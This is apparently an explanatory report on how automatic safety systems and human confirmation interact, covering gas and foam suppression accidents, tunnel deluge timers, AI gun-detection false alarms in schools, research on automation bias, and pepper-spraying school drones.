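The firm's interlock allowed the gas to discharge only when the door was shut, so that someone who discovered a fire could pull the handle, walk out and close the door behind them. The firm had put the handle inside to stop anyone from releasing gas on colleagues they couldn't see. Both precautions relied on the door being open when somebody pulled the handle. Because the door was already shut, the interlock allowed the gas to discharge immediately.

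No detector was involved, so this was not a false alarm by an automatic system. The handle had no label about carbon dioxide, and there was no countdown. OSHA recommended a circuit that disables the handle if the door is already closed, an intercom, and a procedure for making sure the vault is empty. The circuit is the strongest of these measures because it would have worked even though the guard had missed someone.

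A headcount can fail in the same way. In another case in WorkBoat's account, after a servicing mistake, technicians decided to release a ship's whole supply of carbon dioxide into the engine room. The crew checked that everyone was out but missed a Coast Guard inspector. His partner noticed he was missing, and a second search found him before the release.

### Later deaths and stricter rules

When EPA did its review, NFPA 12 allowed carbon dioxide in occupied rooms if owners took precautions. Over the following decade, NFPA began to require lock-out valves, as well as alarms and delays that run on gas pressure so they still work if the electronics fail. Owners had to add these to existing systems. NFPA also barred most new systems that would flood a normally occupied room with carbon dioxide.

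Carbon dioxide from fire suppression systems continued to kill workers elsewhere. In May 2019, ten people died on a cargo ship under maintenance in Shandong, China. In April 2021, at least four workers died in an underground car park in Tokyo when the gas discharged while they were replacing ceiling panels. Two other fatal releases had occurred in Japanese car parks in the previous five months. Japan then required a valve that workers can close before entering, and since April 2023 new automatic systems have needed two fire signals before releasing the gas.

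Replacing carbon dioxide with another agent does not remove the problem. In March 2016, contractors were upgrading fire protection at the Bangkok headquarters of Siam Commercial Bank when an aerosol system went off in a basement document store. Eight people died. The victims were again working in a protected room whose system could still discharge.

### Foam in aircraft hangars

The best counts of discharges with and without a fire come from aircraft hangars. Until recently, the American standard, NFPA 409, required foam in most medium-sized and large hangars. The committee that wrote it worried about burning pools of spilled fuel, and argued in 1984 that tests had never shown water alone to be effective against large pool fires.

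Two surveys from the University of Maryland give very different odds that a discharge is a response to a fire.

| Survey | Discharges | For a fire | Accidental | Unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly insurers, 2004 to 2019 | 174 | 37 | 137 | 0 |
| Military and airlines, 2004 to 2020 | 233 | 1 | 201 | 31 |

*Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars* (Milke, Behera and colleagues, 2019) and a follow-up with the same title (Milke, Brondum and colleagues, 2021) provide two surveys in which most discharges were not for a fire. About one discharge in five was for a fire in the insurers' survey, compared with only one in 200 of those with a known cause in the military and airline survey. Insurers may hear about fires more often than about harmless foam spills, which would explain part of the gap.

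In the later survey, the accidental discharges killed one person and injured at least 21. In January 2014, foam filled a hangar at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and killed a contractor, according to PHCPPros' *High expansion foam for DoD aircraft hangars revisited*. SFPE's *Aircraft Hangar High Expansion Foam Incident*, which appears to describe the same accident, says that a valve on the ordinary sprinkler system froze and burst. The escaping water triggered a switch designed to detect a sprinkler fighting a fire, and the foam came on.

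More accurate fire detectors would have prevented few of these discharges, because false detection caused only 10 of the 201 in the later survey. Failures of the suppression system caused 88, weather 40, human error or deliberate activation 36, and mistakes during inspection or maintenance 22. The other 5 had several causes. At Eglin, requiring a second condition, such as heat at the ceiling, might have stopped the burst valve from starting the foam.

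The surveys are less convincing on cost. In the insurers' survey, the average damage was about $745,000 for an accidental discharge and $740,000 for a discharge in a fire, both excluding clean-up. The foam may still have reduced fire damage, since nobody knows what the fires would have destroyed without it. The National Air Transportation Association, whose members pay for such systems, helped fund the study. The 2021 follow-up reports an increase of almost one accidental discharge a year, but its figures peak at 38 in 2015 and fall to 4 in 2019 before rising to 12.

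There is still a good case that foam was solving a rare problem. None of the 37 fires in the first survey involved fuel spilled from an aircraft, according to AviationPros' *NFPA 409 and Fire Suppression in 2023*. Coast Guard records from 2016 to 2020 list only 5 of 856 jet fuel spills as hangar spills. The same table oddly counts another 20, labeled "maintenance or defueling in hangar", as spills elsewhere, but including them would still put hangars at under 3% of the total.

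The 2022 edition of NFPA 409 gave hangar owners alternatives to foam, including floors that drain spilled fuel away. The Air Force also reviewed its hangars and tested ways to convert their foam systems after several discharges submerged aircraft and damaged equipment. Requiring a person to approve each discharge would have been another option, but hangars are often empty at night, when a fire could spread unnoticed. A false activation does much less harm with a sprinkler and a drain, so the system can discharge without waiting for someone to approve it.

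### A tunnel operator with a deadline

Road tunnels use a compromise between human confirmation and automatic discharge. Many have a deluge system, in which the nozzles in a section of tunnel are always open and all release water when a valve opens. According to the trade journal Tunnel, Australia and Japan have used these systems for decades, while European tunnels have tended to use water mist. Deluge systems have been less common in the United States.

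In a road tunnel, a false activation sprays water as heavy as a downpour on drivers who may be moving at full speed. Even in a real fire, the spray cools the smoke, brings some of it down from the ceiling to where people are walking, and makes the exits harder to see. The National Academies says the benefits of controlling the fire typically outweigh these effects. Before the system discharges, an operator watching the cameras can stop the traffic, check which section is burning, and see whether the alarm came from a fire or a hot exhaust.

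But an operator may be busy with the crash that caused the fire, so South Australia's specification sets a time limit on the decision. A heat-sensing cable along the tunnel sends an alarm to the control room. If nobody acknowledges the alarm within the limit, the fire system automatically starts the deluge in at least the section with the fire and the next one downstream. The water must reach full strength within 60 seconds of activation.

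The specification leaves the length of the wait to each tunnel. Earlier guidance in NFPA 502, the American road tunnel standard, recommended a manual deluge with an automatic release after no more than three minutes. In the fire model above, a very fast fire takes about three minutes to reach 6 megawatts, roughly the output of a burning car. After six minutes, a lorry fire could reach 25 megawatts.

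The timer in South Australia stops when the operator acknowledges the alarm, even if they haven't decided what to do. They could silence the alarm to take a phone call and then forget it, as British signallers forgot an open crossing while dealing with something else. A second timer that started the water unless the operator had refused it would cover that case.

According to another National Academies report, discharging the water too late is also more dangerous because it produces huge volumes of hot steam, and turning the water off before the fire is out can let the fire reignite, perhaps explosively. The override should therefore be easy to use before the discharge and much harder to use afterwards, unless someone can see that there was never a fire.

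The Burnley Tunnel fire in Melbourne shows that early water can keep a tunnel fire from spreading. CORDIS's *Tunnel trouble* reports that several lorries and cars collided there on 23 March 2007 and burst into flames, with temperatures above 1,000 °C. Three people died in the crash, but more than 400 others escaped and the fire hardly spread. Intelligent Transport's *Tunnel fire safety systems* compares the Burnley fire with a probably less severe one in Switzerland's St Gotthard Tunnel in 2001, which had no deluge system. That fire spread along a line of vehicles and killed 11 people.

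The comparison makes the deluge look slightly more effective than it was, because traffic in the Gotthard runs both ways through a single tube, while in the Burnley Tunnel it runs one way and drivers beyond the crash could drive out. Both accounts of the Burnley fire describe the deluge as automatic, but neither explains whether an operator had first accepted the alarm, so the fire is good evidence for speed but poor evidence that a machine should make the decision.

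### Nozzles that aim themselves

A newer kind of system locates the fire before spraying it. Automist Smartscan, a British system for homes, scans the room with an infrared sensor after an alarm and sends water mist toward the hottest area without waiting for a person to confirm. As with a sprinkler, there is little reason to require confirmation, because mist sprayed into the wrong corner of a living room is mostly a nuisance.

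In tall public halls, hot air may take too long to reach sprinklers at the ceiling. Chinese stations, stadiums and exhibition halls use nozzles that find flames with infrared sensors or cameras and turn toward them. The 2021 national standard GB 51427 covers these systems. In automatic mode, at least two nozzles must locate the fire before one or two start to spray. They can do this without a person's confirmation, even when the hall is occupied. Staff can also operate the nozzles from the control room or on the spot.

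An aimed jet, unlike a sprinkler, can hurt someone with the force of its water. A nozzle discharging 20 litres a second at 8 bar throws water at about 40 metres a second. Near the nozzle, the stream pushes with roughly 800 newtons, twice the peak force that the European standard allows a powered gate to exert in a narrow gap. The jet spreads out and slows before it reaches people far below, but somebody on a balcony could be much closer. A camera might also mistake welding, or flames shown on an advertising screen, for a fire. Requiring a second type of sensor to detect heat before discharge would prevent false alarms from screens but not from welding. The nozzle should also have an interlock that stops it from firing when someone is in the jet's path.

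Mobile firefighting robots have usually relied on a person to aim. The Colossus, which Paris firefighters took into Notre-Dame in 2019, and the Thermite, which Los Angeles bought the following year, are remote-controlled tracked vehicles with water cannons. Firefighters can operate them from outside a collapsing building and still make all the decisions.

In one part of XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition that began in 2023 and scheduled its finals for 2026, teams must use autonomous systems to find and put out a fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres within ten minutes. The systems must also leave decoy fires alone, which tests for false activations as well as speed. However, success in open country would not show that the same machine could discharge safely in a station, where it would also have to detect people between it and the flames.

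## Can a person catch the errors of an AI threat alarm?

A camera that mistakes a harmless object for a gun causes harm only when a school locks down or the police arrive with guns drawn. Companies that sell AI weapon detection therefore have people check alerts before they reach the police, so these companies' record is a good test of human confirmation.

### From a camera picture to a police call

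Gun-detection software in schools runs on the existing security cameras. It labels the objects in each video frame, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). It scores how likely each possible gun is to be real, and if the score passes a set threshold, a person reviews the picture. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also sends reviewers more pictures of objects like umbrellas and phones. Because guns are rare, most pictures with a score of 90% may still show something harmless.

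*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two rounds of review for alerts from Omnilert, a Virginia company with software in more than 600 schools. Omnilert's staff review an alert first, and if they approve it, school staff decide whether to call the police. The alert can include video and an enlarged image that highlights the suspected weapon.

Analysts at ZeroEyes, a competitor in Pennsylvania, never see a live feed. The company told Undark that their screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. The analysts can stop a false alarm, but they cannot notice a gun that the software missed.

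Sellers claim very quick reviews. Omnilert says its staff can verify an alert in as little as three seconds, and that the system can call the police or lock doors two seconds later. In *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation* (2026), ZeroEyes claims that it takes three to five seconds to get from detection to a reviewed alert. Both figures are best cases from press releases. The closest thing to an outside check is a school system's published timeline, which shows that its own staff took one to two minutes to review an alert that Omnilert had approved within seconds.

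### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a lift with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps and put the empty packet in his pocket, according to Griffin (2025). Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. A company spokesperson said the image "closely resembled a gun" and that Omnilert had verified it and forwarded it to the school system, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

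The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
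| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the crisp packet. Four students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers forced all four to their knees and handcuffed them.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police. The principal, who was meant to receive it only for information, opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture on a phone. The investigators found that zooming in could make someone overlook the cancellation text. The principal reported noticing it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

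The company's check failed when its staff approved a picture of a boy with a crisp packet. The school system's check caught the mistake within two minutes, but the cancellation was only another text message and didn't block anything. The decisive failure was that the principal could still start a police response by contacting an officer directly, and neither that officer nor the station had to check whether the alert still stood. Kenwood had no equivalent of a railway interlocking, which would have kept the signal at red.

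The police also had chances to stop the response. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the complaint alleges the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on this. The principal's doubts may also not have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with one.

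Principals should still be able to call the police, because they might see a real gun in an alert that the reviewers had cancelled by mistake. The school system now tells administrators to speak directly to its senior safety staff if they have concerns. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Printing "cancelled" across the picture itself would also help, because someone zooming in would be unlikely to miss it.

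The inspector general found no racial bias, noting that the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that does not use race can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for instance if it is less accurate on dark skin in poor light. To rule that out, someone would have to compare false alarms across groups.

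### How often are the alarms wrong?

The Kenwood alert was one of thousands that Baltimore County staff have received since 2023. Fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the plaintiffs present this as a false positive rate above 99%. But an alert can be correct and still need no response, for example if it detects a police officer's own gun.

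The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. That would be about one every two weeks for each of the county's 165 schools, or about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted.

Some false alarms lead to a police search or a lockdown before anyone catches the error. In November 2025, police went to Parkville High School in Baltimore County after an Omnilert warning, and staff moved students so that officers could search the building. The officers found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. In Oviedo, Florida, a middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet. Human analysts are supposed to confirm such alerts first, but "that extra human layer apparently failed", Jacobs wrote in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged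 a clarinet*.

Reviewers see only what the software flags, so they cannot catch a gun it misses. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before he shot himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun-detection software, which did not detect the gun. The company told Undark that the shooter had not brandished it in view of any camera running the software.

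There is almost no independent data on accuracy. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody knows yet how well they work in the real world. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total combines real and fake guns and comes without a count of false alarms. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where a system identified six real firearms. That suggests the technology can find guns, but the number it missed is unknown.

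In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. Students walk through these scanners at the school entrance. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv agreed to an order that bars it from making unsupported claims and lets certain schools cancel their contracts.

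Evolv's scanners respond to metal, and the FTC's complaint called the difference between them and metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", according to the digital rights group EFF. The scanners have one advantage over a camera system for the person reviewing an alarm, which is that a guard who doubts the machine can open the bag.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 27 high schools in Baltimore City, whose school system is separate from the county's, together process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% trigger an alert. That is roughly 155 alerts per school. If each bag search took 20 seconds, the searches would take about 52 minutes of staff time at each school every morning. Officials reported no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. They say the scanners seem to deter students from bringing weapons, which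 is possible, but these figures can't show it.

### Why people go along with a machine

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simple simulator whose instruments were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

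Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

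Newer AI produces the same effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a large language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, and their training had covered how to evaluate it critically.

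Another 2025 experiment, *Bias in the Loop* by Beck and colleagues, gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. This suggests that reviewers will approve more false weapon alerts if cancelling takes three screens and a written reason while approving takes one click.

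Researchers have found some remedies. In a follow-up by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) got people to rely less on bad advice by making them pause or decide for themselves before seeing it, but people liked those designs least.

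None of these experiments involved gun alerts. A weapon reviewer with three seconds and one picture may do worse than the doctors and students, who had more evidence and more time. But the three officials in Baltimore County rejected an alert that reportedly had a 90% confidence rating.

### When a real gun is the exception

People get worse at noticing things during a long watch. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than a quarter afterwards. ZeroEyes' blank screens partly avoid this problem, because analysts only have to look when an alert comes in.

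Almost all the alerts are false, so the person checking them rarely sees a real threat. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

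A person reviewing weapon alerts also has a strong reason to confirm them. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", and an employee who believes this will confirm any doubtful alert. We can't tell from Baltimore County's figures which tendency is stronger, because they don't include how many alerts for real guns the reviewers cancelled, if any.

### Two looks at the same picture

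In the earlier invented example of a street barrier, 1% of alerts are real, and the reviewer approves 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. An approved alert therefore has about a 15% chance of being real.

The 5% error rate is probably too optimistic if it comes from a test on ordinary pictures, because the reviewer sees only the pictures that the software thinks show guns. Bad lighting or an odd hand position can fool a person much as they fool the software. If the reviewer approves half of these harder false alarms, the chance that an approved alert is real falls to less than 2%, barely higher than before the review. A second reviewer who sees the same picture may add just as little.

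If the second reviewer can check something else, such as another camera, and so approves 90% of the remaining real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, the chance that an approved alert is real rises from under 2% to about 25%. Three out of four approved alerts would still be false, and the officers on their way to the school ought to know that.

### Does human review excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice from the algorithms and override good advice. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the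 results.

Baltimore County officials and Omnilert came close to illustrating his point after police handcuffed a boy over a crisp packet. The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check, and Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". If people are there to catch the mistakes, a detector can make almost any number of them and still count as working, and the person who misses one is likely to get the blame.

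Defenders of human review can point to the same county, where staff cancelled the Kenwood alert in two minutes and have kept the great majority of thousands of alerts from reaching the police. If the lawyer's figure is right, sending every alert straight to a patrol car would have brought armed officers to schools needlessly about 12 times a day. People can be unreliable overseers, as Green found, and still filter out some false alarms.

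This is a good argument for keeping the reviewers if a school has the detector, but a weak one for buying the detector. Without Omnilert, nobody would have called the police about Allen. Green wants an agency to first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review. For weapon detection, that would mean publishing how many guns the system finds, how many it misses and how many false alarms get past the reviewers. Seminole County, where the clarinet caused the lockdown, pays $250,000 for its subscription and has given no figures on confirmed threats.

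### What a useful review needs

The reviewer needs evidence beyond the frame that triggered the alarm. Allen had been outside for about half an hour, so earlier footage might have shown him eating. A call to the coach who gave him the crisps could also have cleared up the mistake. The reviewer should also watch the clip before seeing the score or the highlighted object, since people rely less on a machine when they must form their own view first.

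The time a person has to check an alert should depend on what the alert triggers. Three seconds may be enough before locking classroom doors that still open from the inside, but not before officers point guns at a child. A longer check, though, would delay help if the gun were real. According to the complaint, police dispatched officers to Kenwood at 7:21 and the first arrived two minutes later, so a two-minute check could double the wait. A patrol car could set off while staff are still checking, as long as the officers know the alert is unconfirmed and someone can turn them back.

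Reviewers also need the authority to reject alerts. A reviewer who rejects a real alert may have to live with someone's death, while one who approves a false alert can say they were being careful. Management should count both kinds of mistake and support reviewers who reject alerts for good reasons.

Measuring how often reviewers miss guns requires showing them images known to contain guns. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and a school system could send its reviewers staged alerts that never reach the police. Reviewers would then also see guns more often. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of guns, a school system would need them to review about 300 staged guns without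 missing any.

Finally, a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and they have to act on it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A screenshot makes this worse because it doesn't update with the alert. The police dispatcher should therefore check the alert's current status with the safety office before sending armed officers, and radio them if it changes. At Kenwood, eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, so the dispatcher would probably have learned of the cancellation from one call to the safety office.

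## Should a machine use force or restraint on a person without a human decision?

At Kenwood, the software only supplied a picture, and police officers pointed the guns. Some American schools are now installing drones that could reach a suspect before the police do and ram him or spray him with pepper gel. A pilot flies each drone, but the company that runs them has already loosened one of the human checks on force.

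### Who decides now

At Southwestern High School in Shelbyville, Indiana, police can release smoke from the hallway ceilings to block an intruder's view, according to Holden (2015). Cameras send pictures to the county sheriff's office, WHAS11 reports, so an officer can look before releasing the smoke. When the fire alarm sounds, pupils stay where they are until an administrator has checked the hallways on video, according to the National Sheriffs' Association. This protects them from an attacker who sets off the alarm to draw people out, but it delays evacuation in a real fire.

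The drones come from Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, which calls its system Campus Guardian Angel. They are kept in boxes in the hallways until a teacher or administrator presses an emergency button. Pilots in Austin then fly them through the building and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds, as Blad explains in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026). An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026) says the drones use AI gun detection, but in the more detailed accounts a person raises the alarm.

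The drone pilot first orders the suspect through a loudspeaker to drop the gun. If he refuses, the pilot can go on to sirens, pepper balls, flash-bangs and finally ramming, according to The Washington Times (2025). At that time, only a sworn school officer could authorise force. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, was saying it would ask the police for permission but would not wait for it. A person still decides whether to use force, but for a school in Florida that person may now be a contractor in Texas instead of a police officer.

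Far fewer schools have working drones than the publicity suggests. The Washington Times described a pilot programme with 500 drones at dozens of schools, but counted only five schools hosting tests that year in the same article. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a demonstration at a high school in Boerne, while another Texas district said it was not proposing to use the drones across its schools. By July 2026 at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get the system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). WTXL reported that workers were still finishing installation at three Florida high schools in August. Roebuck found at least five schools where the system was not yet live in October, and nobody had used it in a real shooting.

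Broward County, home to one of the three Florida schools, has not authorised any specific capability for the drones, including pepper spray, according to Roebuck. Mithril reportedly also discussed adding Tasers and pellet guns, but FindLaw says the school refused because these weapons might hit the wrong person.

In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, halted development of a remotely operated Taser drone it had proposed for schools, after a mass resignation from its ethics board. The board worried that the drone would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Another American company, Brecourt Solutions, is developing a drone meant to disable a shooter's gun rather than the shooter. The drone relies mainly on a human operator, and nobody has independently verified the company's tests, according to Volný's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*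 (2026).

Police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with a bomb carried by a robot. American police have not used a robot for lethal force since, according to the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University. By about 2016, police in Lucknow, India, had obtained five drones to pepper-spray crowds, according to *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), a draft paper by Peter Asaro, a scholar of robot ethics at the New School in New York. News reports on the RT-G, a spherical robot that Chinese police have taken on patrol, list a net launcher and tear gas among its equipment, though this does not show that police have used either on anyone.

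### A school shooting in virtual reality

In all these cases a person decides whether to use force. The most detailed evidence on a robot that chooses its own moves comes from a simulation at Penn State University. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), 150 men played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each man first toured the building, because most school shooters know their school well, and then had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he could.

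Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way. An aggressive robot raced to where its software predicted he would be five seconds later, while a passive one followed him at a distance of five metres. The robots also had one of three levels of distraction: their presence alone, a siren and flashing lights, or a siren, flashing lights and smoke.

McClurg tested four of the six combinations of two styles and three levels. He tested the passive style only at the highest level because participants in pilot runs rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke. Each group, including one with no robot, had 30 men.

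| Condition | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, presence only | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The best robot cut the number of victims by 46.6%, and smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. When McClurg added smoke to an aggressive robot with a siren and lights, the average number of victims fell from 29.2 to 18.8, a difference that remained statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The siren and lights alone made no significant difference, and with smoke, the aggressive style was not significantly better than the passive one. The average benefit across all the robots was 25.5%, which narrowly missed significance after the correction.

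McClurg tested smoke only with a robot. Ceiling devices like those in Indiana might work as well, without the risk of a robot running someone over.

McClurg's paper says in one place that the control group, the men without a robot, came from an earlier study, and in another that they were part of this one. If they came from the earlier study, some of the 46.6% may reflect differences between the two groups of volunteers. This problem does not affect the comparison between robots with and without smoke, which needs no control group.

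The simulation also did not measure how smoke might harm people trying to escape. Once alarmed, a simulated student hid 75% of the time and tried to escape 25% of the time. Smoke makes little difference to someone hiding behind a closed door, but it may be deadly for someone looking for an exit. McClurg lists slower evacuation as a topic for future study.

The shooters were played by volunteers, but earlier work by the same researchers found that role players resembled real shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The robots were less realistic because their sensors and motors worked perfectly and the cameras gave them the shooter's exact location, so they never went after the wrong person. The study estimates how much harm a robot could prevent when an alarm is true, but not how often alarms would be true or how badly the robot might hurt bystanders.

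McClurg did not compare robots that acted at once with robots that waited for a person to decide, but his figures allow a rough estimate. The best robot spared about 16 people in 300 seconds, or one every 18 seconds. If that benefit built up evenly, a ten-second check would have added about half a victim per attack. Real attacks may do more of their harm at the start, in which case the check would add more.

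### Speed, fear and limited force

Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds. The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville lasted 17 seconds. If a person takes ten seconds to decide, more than half of an attack that short is over. This is the best argument for letting the machine act by itself.

But the company's own targets suggest that replacing its pilots would save little time. It aims to respond in 5 seconds, confront the shooter in 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" him in 50. Software could save most of the first 5 seconds and whatever time the pilot spends deciding to use force. The drones would still have to fly to the shooter, and they cannot get through closed doors unless somebody opens them. Finding him may also take time. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons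 at once, and that the gunman may already have moved to another part of the building.

Supporters of police robots also point out that a robot need not protect its own life. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, published the argument that a remote operator is under no pressure to shoot before being shot. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, suggests that suspects may suffer fewer injuries if robots help with arrests and searches. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) argue that fewer face-to-face encounters would be one way to reduce police misconduct.

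These are good arguments for keeping the officer at a distance, but they give no reason to remove the pilot, because a remote pilot is as far from danger as a programmer. Distance may also make force more likely. According to the Policing Project, opponents of armed robots fear that police will use force more readily against a figure on a screen.

A robot can also use less force than an officer with a pistol, and someone sprayed with pepper gel by mistake will usually recover. Suppose that one confrontation in a hundred involves a real attacker (an invented figure), and that the drones then spare 16 people, as in the simulation. They would wrongly confront 99 people, or about six for each person spared. Most parents would probably accept six needless sirens to keep one child from being shot, but far fewer would accept six children being rammed at 60 mph (97 km/h).

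The case for acting without confirmation is therefore much stronger for a siren than for a collision. Flash-bangs and pepper rounds fall between the two, and the company does not treat them as harmless. It has insurance of up to $5 million for each injury they cause to a bystander.

### The airsoft player

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a group plays airsoft, a game with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports them for trespassing, and the police send in a drone ahead of the officers. When the drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle, it fires a Taser at her.

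Acting quickly only did harm here, because nobody was in danger and a few more seconds might have shown that the man was unhurt. Taking the frightened officer out of the building did not save her from being shot with the Taser. The limit on force did help, because a Taser is much less likely to kill than a bullet.

The woman's case also tests the objection that force requires an understanding of context. Under international standards, as Asaro's draft summarises them, police may use force only when necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury. Force must also be discriminate and proportionate, and police must account for it to the public. The woman's rifle and her shot looked like an imminent threat, but the other players' behaviour and a complaint about trespassing rather than gunfire were clues that it was a game.

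People miss such clues too. Colledanchise mentions a disabled man in Sweden who was carrying a toy gun when three police officers shot him dead. So the woman's case does not prove that a human operator would have spared her, but an operator could at least have asked her what she was doing or phoned the person who complained.

### Someone who cannot hear or obey

A warning can separate attackers from everyone else only if everyone else can respond to it. Asaro's draft describes a deaf man whom police shot for failing to follow spoken orders, after he had tried to tell the officer that he was deaf. A warning from a drone's loudspeaker could be just as useless to him, or to a pupil who is having a seizure, does not understand English or has frozen in terror.

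Even if few innocent people are unable to obey an order, they can make up most of those who disobey it. Suppose one in 100 people the system confronts is an attacker, 90% of attackers ignore the order, and 5% of everyone else cannot hear, understand or obey it. Among 10,000 people, 90 attackers and 495 others would fail to comply. Although 95% of the innocent people would obey, about 85% of those who did not would be innocent. A machine that treated disobedience as proof of bad intentions would therefore use force mostly on people who could not obey.

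Flashing a written order would help the deaf man but not the pupil having a seizure. A human has to find out why the person is not responding.

Others can obey orders but have nothing to surrender. Taki Allen had no gun to drop at Kenwood, so he needed to explain himself to somebody who could change their mind. The school drones have a two-way loudspeaker, so a pilot can hear an explanation, though perhaps not over a siren.

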